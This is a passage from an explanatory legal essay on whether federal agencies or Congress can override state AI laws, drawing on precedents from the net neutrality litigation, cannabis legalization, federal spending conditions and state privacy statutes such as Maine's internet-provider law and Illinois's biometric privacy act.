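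New York went further and regulated prices. Its Affordable Broadband Act of 2021 required providers to offer low-income households a basic connection for at most $15 a month, or a faster one for at most $20. A trial judge blocked it in June 2021, finding both field and conflict preemption. The two sides then agreed to turn that order into a final judgment so that one appeal could settle the case.

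In the Second Circuit's *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024), two of three judges reversed the decision. The companies argued that only the federal government could regulate the price of interstate communications, but eleven states had regulated cable television prices when cable, like broadband today, fell under Title I. The majority also thought it odd to find the field occupied when it had no federal price rules. Congress can bar state rules without setting federal ones, but the Supreme Court has said that it cannot do so "subtly." On conflict preemption, the judges followed the reasoning of *Mozilla* and the California case. They added that several of the plaintiffs had lobbied for the lighter Title I classification and were now asking the court to save them from its foreseeable consequences.

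In December 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal, and the New York law took effect the following month, almost four years after the state passed it.

### The dissents, and what the rulings left open

Judge Richard Sullivan dissented in the New York case. He thought the court could not hear the appeal because New York had agreed to the judgment against it after only a preliminary ruling. On the merits, he agreed with the companies that federal law overrode the price caps. According to the majority, he accepted two arguments. The first was that the Communications Act covers "all interstate and foreign communication," and that courts had read similar wording in the federal gas and electricity laws as excluding the states. The second was that the FCC had used a power Congress gave it when it reclassified broadband, and had done so specifically to prevent price regulation.

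The majority had a good answer on the wording. When Congress passed the gas and electricity laws, the Supreme Court had already held that states could not regulate wholesale sales across state lines, so Congress was regulating what the states could not. The other argument, from Judge Stephen Williams's dissent on the preemption part of *Mozilla*, has more force. He objected in essence that the power to choose light regulation does little good if the states can restore heavy regulation. That is a problem for a company that runs one network across many states, but it comes from the statute, and Congress could solve it by extending the Title II power to exclude states so that it also covers information services. If an agency could exclude the states because its policy would otherwise work badly, the limit in *Louisiana* would barely restrict agencies.

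The rulings left open the possibility that the FCC could override some state laws. The *Mozilla* judges called it "wholly premature" to decide whether the 2018 repeal might conflict with a particular state law, because no state law was before them. The California and New York courts later found no conflict with the laws they considered. An older Ninth Circuit case, *California v. FCC* (1994), shows what kind of override might succeed. In 1986 the FCC had let regional telephone companies sell information services without setting up separate businesses, if they followed certain safeguards. Some states still wanted the separation. The court allowed the FCC to override them because their requirements would have kept the federal measure from working. In that case state rules obstructed a lawful federal regulation, whereas in 2018 the FCC had only removed a regulation.

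### *Loper Bright* and the end of the federal rules

In April 2024, under President Biden, the FCC moved broadband back to Title II and restored net neutrality. Two months later the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider an agency's view, but they no longer have to accept it just because it is reasonable.

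On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the new approach in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. It held that broadband is an information service because providers give customers the ability to retrieve and use information, and that the FCC therefore cannot impose net neutrality rules. The advocacy groups that had defended the rules decided that year not to appeal to the Supreme Court. Unless the Supreme Court or Congress intervenes, a future administration cannot restore the rules by changing the classification, as earlier administrations did.

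The fight over net neutrality had lasted about twenty years, counting from 2005, when the FCC first punished a provider for blocking a competitor's service. The dispute over whether states could pass their own rules lasted seven years, from the 2018 order to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the New York case. It produced a clear principle that an agency without power to regulate has no power to preempt state law. Three appeals courts applied the principle, and it held whichever party controlled the agency. But the Supreme Court has never ruled on state net neutrality laws, so other circuits could still disagree.

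The industry won in the Sixth Circuit, but the ruling makes it harder for providers to get federal protection from state rules. One section of the Communications Act requires the FCC to override state and local laws that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications services. In August 2026, when a broadband company asked the agency to override a city's franchise requirements, a Minneapolis suburb replied that the request must fail because courts have held that broadband is not a telecommunications service, according to Law360's *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says*.

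The companies and the federal government are still trying to limit state regulation of broadband. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reported in September 2026 that a cable group was asking the FCC to use its new rules on network construction to stop states from regulating broadband prices. Federal grants also put pressure on states. In November, California agreed to accept $1.8 billion in federal broadband money but told the agency in charge that it did not think it had to stop enforcing its net neutrality law, according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*.

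### Whether the FCC can override state AI laws

In September 2025, before Trump's order, the FCC asked whether state or local AI rules were obstacles to building wired networks. It did so in a notice of inquiry, which collects comments and changes no rules. Trump's order would have the FCC go further and consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.

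Under the net neutrality cases, a court would first ask whether Congress gave the FCC power over the subject. The agency's best argument is probably the section on telecommunications services that the Minneapolis suburb's opponent relied on. If a state law stopped a telephone company from using AI to route calls or detect faults, the FCC could argue that the law effectively prohibited the company from providing service. But few state AI laws come close to that, and the same section lets states protect consumers. The section also does not help the companies the administration is most concerned about, such as OpenAI and xAI, because they do not provide telecommunications services when they train a model or run a chatbot.

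The FCC could instead rely on its general authority under Title I, since chatbots reach their users over wires and radio waves. It would then have to link an AI disclosure standard to a specific duty that Congress gave it, and it is hard to see which one. If the agency cannot require net neutrality from the companies that own the wires, it is unlikely to have broader power over software that uses them.

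Even a valid federal disclosure rule might not displace stricter state laws. When the FCC repealed net neutrality, it still required providers to disclose any blocking, throttling or paid priority. In the California case, the industry argued that this requirement left no room for further state rules, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument.

On December 17, 2025, 23 state attorneys general, including those of Republican-led Tennessee and Utah, wrote to the FCC that it lacks the authority to preempt state AI laws, as Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* reports. They seem likely to win if the agency ever claims that authority. The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding that Trump requested, which must wait for the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws.

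### The FTC's theory of "truthful" output

The FTC has a better starting position because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, and nobody disputes that it applies to AI companies. Trump's order directed the agency to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

The agency's answer, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is so far only a proposal. Its argument has four steps, as law firms have summarized it:

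1. AI companies lead customers to believe that their systems try to give the most accurate answer they can.
2. A company that secretly steers answers toward another goal, such as an ideology, deceives those customers and violates Section 5.
3. The company's motive is irrelevant, so it still deceives customers if it is trying to comply with a state law.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with Section 5, and federal law therefore overrides it.

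The third step is ordinary deception law, and the fourth is sound as far as it goes, since a state could hardly order companies to lie to their customers. The weaknesses are in the first two steps and in whether any real state law fits the description. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) points out that what AI companies have promised about their systems is open to dispute. The FTC accepts that AI systems balance accuracy against brevity and other goals, and it does not treat errors caused by technical limits as deceptive. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. Customers therefore already expect some steering, and the FTC would have to show why they do not expect a company to avoid illegal discrimination.

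The agency's main example is Colorado. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that the state's AI Act appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives. It argued that federal regulation implicitly overrides such a law wherever the two conflict. Colorado had replaced the act in May, several weeks earlier. The proposed statement also covers the new version, under which the agency argues that AI companies could still be liable when a customer uses their product in a discriminatory way. A developer worried about this liability might change its model's answers.

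Suppose a developer adjusts a hiring tool so that it no longer rejects older applicants at a higher rate. The FTC could call it deception if the developer hides the change from employers who expect a ranking on merit alone, but it accepts clear and prominent disclosure as a defense. A company that discloses its adjustments can therefore obey both the state law and Section 5, unless the state forbids disclosure. The FTC would then have to argue that the state law is an obstacle to Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggests it might argue that state laws could push developers to change outputs in ways that are difficult to disclose fully. Courts set a high bar for such arguments, and a risk that some companies will disclose too little probably does not meet it.

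### The states' reply to the FTC

On July 31, 2026, the day comments on the proposal closed, 21 attorneys general filed a joint reply disputing the idea that a model's output is neutral until a state interferes with it (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). They argue that developers shape their models from the start by choosing the training data and training the models to behave in certain ways. They add that correcting biased data can make a model's answers more accurate, and that most customers expect a product to comply with the law.

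Their main legal argument is that only Congress or a court can decide that federal law overrides a state law. They cite *Louisiana*, the case the FCC lost, and note that the FTC Act has no clause that expressly overrides state laws. Congress has written such clauses in other laws, as when it barred states from imposing their own health requirements on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes. A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would likewise bar new substantive state obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. EPIC, the privacy group, also told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law.

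*Louisiana* is less decisive here than the attorneys general imply, because the FTC has power over deception, whereas the FCC had none over net neutrality. A court could find that a state law conflicts with Section 5 whatever the agency thinks. The stronger objection is that the FTC chose to issue a policy statement, which describes how an agency intends to use its powers and does not bind anyone. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had written in the introduction to a regulation that federal law overrode state lawsuits over drug labels. The Supreme Court gave this view no weight and let a patient's lawsuit stand. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have even less reason to defer to an agency's opinion of which state laws its statute overrides.

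The FTC could strengthen its position with a formal rule on deceptive AI practices, which Congress has authorized it to write. The rule would have the force of law and would override conflicting state laws. But the process is slow, and the agency would have to defend the rule in court.

The proposal has some support outside the administration. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, argues that people who rely on AI for important decisions should know if its makers designed it to pursue unexpected goals. He supports the parts of the proposal that follow established law on deception and criticizes the parts that depart from it. That distinction seems right, because the FTC can punish an AI company that misleads its customers without deciding anything about state law.

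The theory could also work against those who favor light regulation. Spencer Fane warns that a later administration could use the same reasoning against state laws that permit practices it dislikes. For example, a state law that exempted companies from revealing how their AI works might then conflict with Section 5.

In August the FTC also announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims, explaining that Section 5 contains no antidiscrimination cause of action. That reading makes it harder to argue that Congress meant Section 5 to displace state discrimination laws, though it does not contradict the agency's theory about Colorado, which concerns deception.

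The proposal was still not final on November 29, 2026, and no court had ruled on its theory. A final statement would not block Colorado's law by itself. A judge would consider whether federal law overrides the state's if Colorado sued a company that raised this argument in its defense, or if a company or the Justice Department sued Colorado first. The cases over California's and New York's internet laws each lasted almost four years. If this one took as long, the courts would not settle it until about 2030, after Trump has left office.

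## Cannabis: a federal ban that states need not enforce

The states won the net neutrality cases because the FCC had no power over the subject. Congress does have power over cannabis and has banned it, and the Supreme Court has upheld the ban. Yet about half the states license shops that sell cannabis to any adult, and most of the others allow medical use. They can do this because the Constitution limits what the federal government can make states do, and because every attempt to get a definitive court ruling on their licensing systems has failed.

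### A valid federal ban

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Congress put marijuana, the statute's word for most cannabis, in Schedule I, which is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The Act made growing, selling or possessing marijuana a crime. In 1996 California voters let patients grow and use it on a doctor's recommendation.

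In 2002 federal agents came to the home of Diane Monson, a California patient growing six cannabis plants. County officers concluded that she was obeying state law, but after a three-hour standoff the federal agents destroyed the plants. Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, sued, arguing that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not extend to cannabis that nobody had sold or taken across a state line.

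In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could ban home-grown medical cannabis even where state law allowed it. The Court relied on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), in which it had upheld a penalty on a farmer who grew too much wheat, some of it for use on his own farm. One farmer hardly affected the national price, but many farmers doing the same would. The justices did not decide whether home-grown cannabis affected the interstate market, only that Congress had a rational basis for thinking so, given how hard it is to tell home-grown cannabis from the rest. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that if Congress could regulate this, it could regulate virtually anything.

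Under *Raich*, Congress almost certainly has the power to pass a national AI law, since a chatbot sold in every state is much more clearly part of interstate commerce than six cannabis plants in a garden.

### What Washington cannot make states do

The anti-commandeering rule prevents the federal government from ordering states to pass, keep or enforce particular laws. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local police chiefs run background checks on people buying handguns. The federal government could run the checks itself, but it could not require state officers to do so.

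*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule to laws that a state wants to repeal. A 1992 federal statute had prohibited states from authorizing sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to allow it. The justices held that Congress could regulate sports betting directly but could not dictate state laws on it. By the same reasoning, Congress can ban cannabis but cannot make Colorado ban it too. This matters in practice because state and local police make almost all marijuana arrests.

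Licensing cannabis is harder for a state to defend than repealing its own penalties. The savings clause of the Controlled Substances Act lets the Act displace a state law only if there is a "positive conflict" between them. A state that stops punishing cannabis users creates no such conflict, but one that licenses growers is arguably helping people commit federal crimes. Oregon's highest court accepted a version of this argument in *Emerald Steel v. Bureau of Labor and Industries* (2010), holding that federal law overrode the part of the state's medical cannabis law that authorized use, so an employer did not have to accommodate a worker who used the drug. Michigan's highest court upheld its state's medical cannabis law in *Ter Beek v. City of Wyoming* (2014) because the part at issue only protected patients from state penalties. The U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether a licensing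 system is valid.

### How the routes to a ruling closed

Nebraska and Oklahoma came closest to getting an answer. Colorado's first recreational shops opened in January 2014, and that December the two neighboring states sued Colorado in the Supreme Court, which can hear disputes between states without a trial court ruling first. They complained that cannabis was flowing over their borders, and they challenged Colorado's licensing system but not its repeal of criminal penalties. The Obama administration urged the justices not to take the case, and in March 2016 they declined it without explanation. Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito dissented. Thomas pointed out that no other court may hear a suit between states, so the refusal left Nebraska and Oklahoma without a court to hear their case.

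Private opponents also failed. In *Safe Streets Alliance v. Hickenlooper* (2017), the Tenth Circuit held that landowners near a Colorado cannabis farm could not sue the state to enforce the federal ban, because Congress had not given private people that right. The court let them sue the growers for racketeering, but a jury rejected that claim the next year.

The Justice Department could have sued Colorado in the federal government's own name, as it had sued Arizona over immigration. Instead, in 2013 it put off any challenge to the legalization laws and told prosecutors to concentrate on priorities such as sales to minors and trafficking into other states. The department had a practical reason not to sue, since a victory might have left cannabis legal under state law but unregulated. A judge could have struck down Colorado's licensing rules but, under the anti-commandeering rule, could not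 have ordered the state to make cannabis a crime again. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the 2013 policy in 2018, but the department still did not sue.

Congress then limited prosecutions without changing the ban. Since December 2014, a rider to the annual spending laws has barred the Justice Department from using its money to prevent states from implementing their medical cannabis laws. The rider does not cover recreational sales. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), which combined ten cases from California and Washington, the Ninth Circuit held that the department could not spend money prosecuting people who had strictly complied with state medical law, and that defendants were entitled to a hearing on whether they had. The First Circuit later interpreted the rider as also protecting people who had committed some minor violations of state rules. Neither court held that medical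 cannabis was legal, and the *McIntosh* judges warned that Congress could restore the funding at any time and that prosecutors could then charge people for past conduct.

Nebraska itself has since legalized medical cannabis, by popular vote in 2024. A longtime opponent challenged the new law, and in September 2026 the state's supreme court held that he lacked standing (Wendling, 2026, *Nebraska Supreme Court Rejects Another Challenge To Voter-Approved Medical Marijuana Law*).

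### New attacks on *Raich*, and rescheduling

In 2021 Thomas wrote that federal policy had become a "half-in, half-out regime" and that a ban on cannabis grown and used within one state might no longer be justified. Canna Provisions, a Massachusetts retailer, and several other cannabis businesses drew on this to argue that *Raich* had depended on Congress's goal of eliminating the whole cannabis market, which Congress had since abandoned by tolerating state sales. The First Circuit rejected the argument in May 2025. It noted that the rider protected only medical cannabis and that the ban still applied in full to commercial sales for other purposes, which were these companies' business. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

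The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court asked to rule on federal ban on home production* reports that the Court has a petition about the ban on distilling spirits at home. The justices may use that case to reconsider the limits of Congress's power, but a ruling against the ban would not necessarily undermine *Raich*, which relied on the fact that Congress was regulating an entire drug market.

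The federal government has meanwhile rescheduled medical cannabis and wants to move marijuana generally to Schedule III, the category for drugs with an accepted medical use and a lower potential for abuse. The Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) page on the proposal, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)*, has transcripts of eleven days of hearings. In August the DEA's lawyers filed a 50-page closing brief asking the agency's judge, Derek Julius, to "expeditiously recommend" the change, according to *Marijuana Rescheduling* (Hasse, 2026). Opponents then tried to reopen the hearing after a federal watchdog found "gaps" in how the government evaluates controlled substances. The judge refused but accepted more briefs on the watchdog's report (Angell, 2026, *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*).

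Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that both sides had filed their last briefs by November 6 and the judge's decision was still pending. His decision will be a recommendation to the DEA, and opponents can challenge the agency's final rule in an appeals court. The rule would let cannabis companies take ordinary business deductions, which the tax code denies to sellers of Schedule I and II drugs. It would not legalize recreational shops, because a Schedule III drug still requires a prescription and federal approval.

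Rescheduling leaves some questions open even for medical cannabis. Angell (2026) reports in *Medical Marijuana Company Petitions Feds To Let Hospitals Administer It* that on December 1 a Massachusetts company petitioned federal agencies to promise not to punish hospitals, hospices and nursing homes that give the drug to registered patients.

### What this means for businesses and safety

A cannabis company with a state license is still breaking federal law, so a bank that accepts its money risks a money-laundering charge. The Treasury Department issued guidance in 2014 on how banks could serve these customers, but many banks still refuse, and some shops rely heavily on cash. The House of Representatives has voted seven times to pass a bill protecting the banks, but the Senate has never passed it.

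Companies cannot legally ship cannabis across state lines, so each state has its own closed market. Courts disagree about whether a state can also reserve its licenses for local residents. The First and Second Circuits have held that the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state discrimination against interstate trade, applies to cannabis licenses. The Ninth Circuit held in January 2026 that it does not. Jensen, Chemerinsky and Deveaux, who represent the losing companies, have asked the Supreme Court to resolve the split (*Petition for Writ of Certiorari*).

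States' safety rules for cannabis differ as much as their markets do. The Environmental Protection Agency normally limits how much of a pesticide may remain on a crop, but it has set no limits for cannabis. California makes laboratories test for 66 pesticides, and other states use different lists. One serving of a recreational edible may contain up to 10 milligrams of THC, the main intoxicating chemical, in Colorado and up to 5 in Massachusetts. Growers usually choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, so they have a reason to favor those that find more THC and fewer contaminants. The Illinois bill that would have AI developers hire their own auditors could create a similar incentive.

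In 2019 and 2020 a lung illness linked to vaping put more than 2,800 Americans in hospital and killed 68. Investigators traced most cases to vitamin E acetate, an oil that sellers used to dilute THC. No federal standard covered THC cartridges, and states banned the additive one at a time. But most cartridges came from friends, dealers and other informal sellers, so a federal standard for licensed products might not have prevented many cases.

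### Why the comparison is weaker for AI

States that permit cannabis can hinder the federal ban by refusing to help enforce it. Refusing to cooperate gives much less protection to state AI laws, which restrict what the Trump administration wants left free. To stop cannabis sales in Colorado, the federal government would need agents to raid shops and prosecutors to charge the owners. To stop Colorado from enforcing an AI law, it needs only one judge to issue an injunction against the attorney general, and the state complies by not enforcing the law.

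The anti-commandeering rule would not prevent Congress from overriding state AI laws either. In *Murphy* the justices distinguished an order to state governments from a law that gives private companies a right. Their example was the airline deregulation law of 1978, which is worded as a command to states not to regulate fares but in effect lets airlines set their own prices. A federal law protecting AI developers from state regulation could work the same way. The 2025 moratorium might have been more vulnerable because it came with no federal rules, but a court could have read it as giving companies a right to avoid state regulation. The anti-commandeering rule would do more to protect a state's choices about its own use of AI, and it would prevent Congress from making state agencies enforce a federal AI law.

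AI disputes also reach court more easily. Cannabis licensing survived partly because its opponents had no right to sue and the Justice Department did not want to. An AI company that must comply with a state law has standing and a strong motive to sue, as xAI did in Colorado and Minnesota. A long stalemate without a ruling is therefore less likely in AI, although a state can still end a case early by repealing its law.

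### Conditions on federal money

Washington can pay states to do what it cannot order them to do. Congress did not set a national drinking age, but in 1984 it decided to withhold 5 percent of certain highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Courts still use the limits that the Supreme Court described in that case:

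1. The spending must serve the general welfare, on which courts almost always defer to Congress.
2. The condition must be clear, so that states know what they are accepting.
3. It must relate to the purpose of the federal program.
4. It cannot require a state to violate the Constitution.
5. The money at stake cannot be so large that states have no real choice.

South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget. *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) was the first case decided on the fifth limit. Congress had threatened to take away all of a state's federal money for Medicaid, the health program for poor people, if the state refused to expand the program. That money made up more than 10 percent of an average state's budget, and seven justices found the threat coercive. After the ruling, states could refuse the expansion and keep their existing funds.

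A condition on federal grants must also come from Congress or an agency that Congress has authorized to impose it. Trump issued an executive order threatening to withhold federal grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the order in 2018 because Congress had not given him that power. The Second Circuit upheld some immigration conditions on police grants in 2020 because it found that the grant statutes authorized them.

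### The broadband funds

In Executive Order 14365, Trump tried to use this tool against state AI laws through leftover money from the broadband program run by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). About half the program's budget is left over, partly because in 2025 the administration made states reopen their bidding to cheaper technologies such as satellite. Louisiana had planned to spend about $1.36 billion, nearly its whole allotment. Its new plan cost $498 million and left more than $860 million, according to Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025).

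The order would make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," but it is doubtful how much federal law allows. The statute that created the program lets states spend leftover money on uses such as helping people get online, and does not mention AI laws. If a court followed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Commerce would have to show that Congress authorized it to add this condition. A group of House Democrats wrote to the agency in March that executive orders do not supersede federal law, and warned that the program could face years of litigation (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2026).

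The condition may also fail the third *Dole* limit. A lawyer quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Want to Keep Non-Deployment Funds* thought the most interesting legal question would be how the agency connects the condition to the program's purposes. Trump seems to have anticipated this question, since he told Commerce to explain how a fragmented set of state AI laws threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. This connection is weak, because a law on hiring software does little to stop anyone from laying cable in a rural county.

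The coercion argument is weaker. Missouri could lose a one-time sum of about $900 million, roughly 2 percent of one year's state budget. That is far less than the Medicaid money at stake in *NFIB*.

No court can test any of this until Commerce issues its overdue list and funding notice. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he hoped guidance on the leftover money would be ready within two months. In June, members of Congress wrote that the delay was itself unlawful, because the statute requires NTIA to approve a single plan for each state that covers both construction and other uses (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026). On June 30 the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). The September 3 notice covered only the new round of construction and left the AI condition to later guidance (Broadband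 Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). Both parties have pressed for the money, and Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana were among the six senators who signed a letter in September (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

The threat has had some effect without being carried out. In April some Missouri lawmakers hesitated to advance an AI bill because they feared losing the $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws without dramatically reducing the number of laws. The effect of the funding threat is hard to separate from that of other pressure, since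 the White House has also intervened in Republican-led states to change AI bills it dislikes.

The same program already has a condition that could reach a court sooner. States must agree not to enforce net neutrality or broadband price laws against companies that receive the grants, anywhere in the state, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*. Washington is trying to obtain through grants what it and the industry failed to win in the net neutrality cases. California objected in November that these terms were vague, but *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration has given its letter little weight. The article puts the state's grant at $1.4 billion, and the $1.8 billion that Law360 reported is probably the full allotment. If California enforces its net neutrality law against a company with a grant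 and Commerce tries to take the money back, a judge would have to decide whether the agency had the power to set the condition.

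## Privacy: state statutes and private lawsuits where Congress has not acted

Congress has never passed a general privacy law or stopped the states from writing their own. Most privacy rules for ordinary American businesses therefore come from state legislatures and the judges who interpret their statutes, much as AI rules do now. Many of the important privacy cases began when a worker, a parent or a Facebook user sued a company for breaking a state law, and the rulings determined how much companies had to pay for violations. Courts hardly played this role in net neutrality or cannabis.

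### Federal laws for single sectors

Each federal privacy law covers one kind of record or business. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers doctors, hospitals and health insurers. Other statutes cover banks, credit bureaus, and websites that collect data from children under 13. Congress protected video rental records in 1988, after a newspaper printed a list of films that the Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented. Because protection depends on who holds the data, a hospital generally may not sell a patient's diagnosis without permission, but HIPAA normally does not cover an app in which the same patient records symptoms.

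These laws also differ in their effect on state law. HIPAA uses floor preemption: its federal minimum overrides weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force. The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars state rules on a list of subjects, even if they are stricter. Anyone who drafts a general privacy law has to choose between these models and decide whether people can sue companies themselves or must rely on officials to do it.

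### The stalled general bills

Democrats have mostly wanted a federal minimum that states can exceed and a right for individuals to sue, while Republicans and business groups have mostly wanted a single national standard that only officials enforce. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was a compromise. It would have overridden most state privacy laws, with exceptions including Illinois's biometric data law, and let people sue after a delay. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it protected people less than her state's law did, and the House never voted on it. Senator Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

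In 2024 Cantwell wrote a successor bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. It would have overridden more state laws, and the committee cancelled its vote after Republican leaders objected. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes the privacy lawyer David Saunders, who blames some of these failures on members of Congress from California and other states who did not want to lose their states' laws.

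Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the latest bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It would bar any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act." The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that welcomed this clause, thinks the clause would override all 21 general state privacy laws it counted. That is probably right, because courts read "relates to" broadly. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that similar words in the airline deregulation law overrode state guidelines on airline fare advertising.

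Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the SECURE Data Act, and they would first have to give a company at least 45 days to fix a violation (Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*). At a House hearing in June, Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC said the bill could override hundreds of state laws and objected that people would have no recourse if a company ignored their request to delete data (IAPP's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*).

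The bill is very unlikely to pass before it lapses at the end of the current Congress in January 2027. In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a general privacy law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small." Meanwhile, new general privacy laws take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028.

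### Maine's law on internet providers

An internet provider can see much of what its customers do online. In 2016, while broadband was a Title II service, the FCC ordered providers to get permission before using or selling sensitive data such as browsing history. Congress cancelled the order in 2017 under the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities in both chambers, with the president's signature, undo a recent regulation. Companies argued that the cancellation also barred the states from adopting a similar rule.

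Maine passed its own version in 2019. Providers there need a customer's consent before they use, sell or disclose the customer's personal information, including data about internet use. They may not refuse service to people who withhold consent, charge them more, or offer a discount to those who agree. Four trade associations sued in February 2020, in *ACA Connects v. Frey*.

In July 2020, Judge Lance Walker of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine rejected the associations' preemption claims in his *Order on Cross Motions for Judgment on the Pleadings*. The associations argued first that Congress had adopted a policy against special privacy rules for internet providers. Walker agreed that the 2017 resolution had the full force of federal law, since both chambers had passed it and the president had signed it. But its text only disapproved one FCC order and declared that order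 to have no effect. The associations quoted senators who had wanted a single set of privacy rules, but Walker refused to infer a federal policy from their speeches. The resolution had returned Maine to its position before 2016, when it was free to legislate.

Second, they argued that Maine's law conflicted with the FCC's 2018 repeal of net neutrality, in which the agency had favored privacy disclosures enforced by the FTC. Walker followed *Mozilla* and rejected the argument. The FCC had decided that it lacked authority over broadband, and he wrote that treating that decision as a ban on state privacy rules "blinks reality."

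His reasoning seems sound and would apply to AI. If Congress cancelled an agency's AI regulation in the same way, states could argue that they remained free to adopt the same rule, though they would have to persuade each new judge.

### Privacy laws as limits on speech

The associations also claimed that Maine had violated their freedom of speech, relying on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont privacy law. Pharmacies keep records of what each doctor prescribes. Data companies such as IMS Health bought these records and turned them into reports that helped drug salespeople tailor their pitches. Vermont's law barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed.

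The justices held, six to three, that Vermont's law restricted speech based on its content and speaker. Researchers could still use the records, and so could the state when it encouraged doctors to prescribe cheaper generic drugs. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances, citing HIPAA as an example. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, considered the law ordinary business regulation and feared that judges would second-guess many similar rules.

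*Sorrell* gives legislators a reason to write broad privacy laws, because a law that restricts only one industry's use of data looks like hostility to that industry. Maine's law was open to the same complaint, since it covered internet providers but not Google and Facebook. Walker accepted that selling customer data counts as speech. But he ruled that *Sorrell* had not replaced the more lenient test for commercial speech, under which a state must show that the harm is real and that its law will reduce it. He had almost no evidence on either point, so he let the claim continue.

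The two sides then spent two years gathering evidence. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *An Internet Privacy Win for Maine Consumers*, Maine's expert was a computer scientist and former chief technologist of the FCC, who explained how providers can access their customers' data. The associations offered a law professor and an advertising executive. In August 2022 Walker allowed Maine's expert to testify and doubted that much of the associations' testimony was admissible. Two weeks later the associations dropped the suit and agreed to pay more than $55,000 of Maine's costs.

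The attorneys general's association credits Walker's rulings for this result, which is plausible, although the association is describing a victory by one of its own members. By giving up its challenge, the industry also avoided a judgment that other states could have cited. Maine kept its law, and no court decided whether it violates the First Amendment.

### Illinois lets people sue

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt, leaving customers unsure who would get their prints. The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and obtain a written release. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue and recover $1,000 if the company was negligent,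 $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or their actual losses if those are higher.

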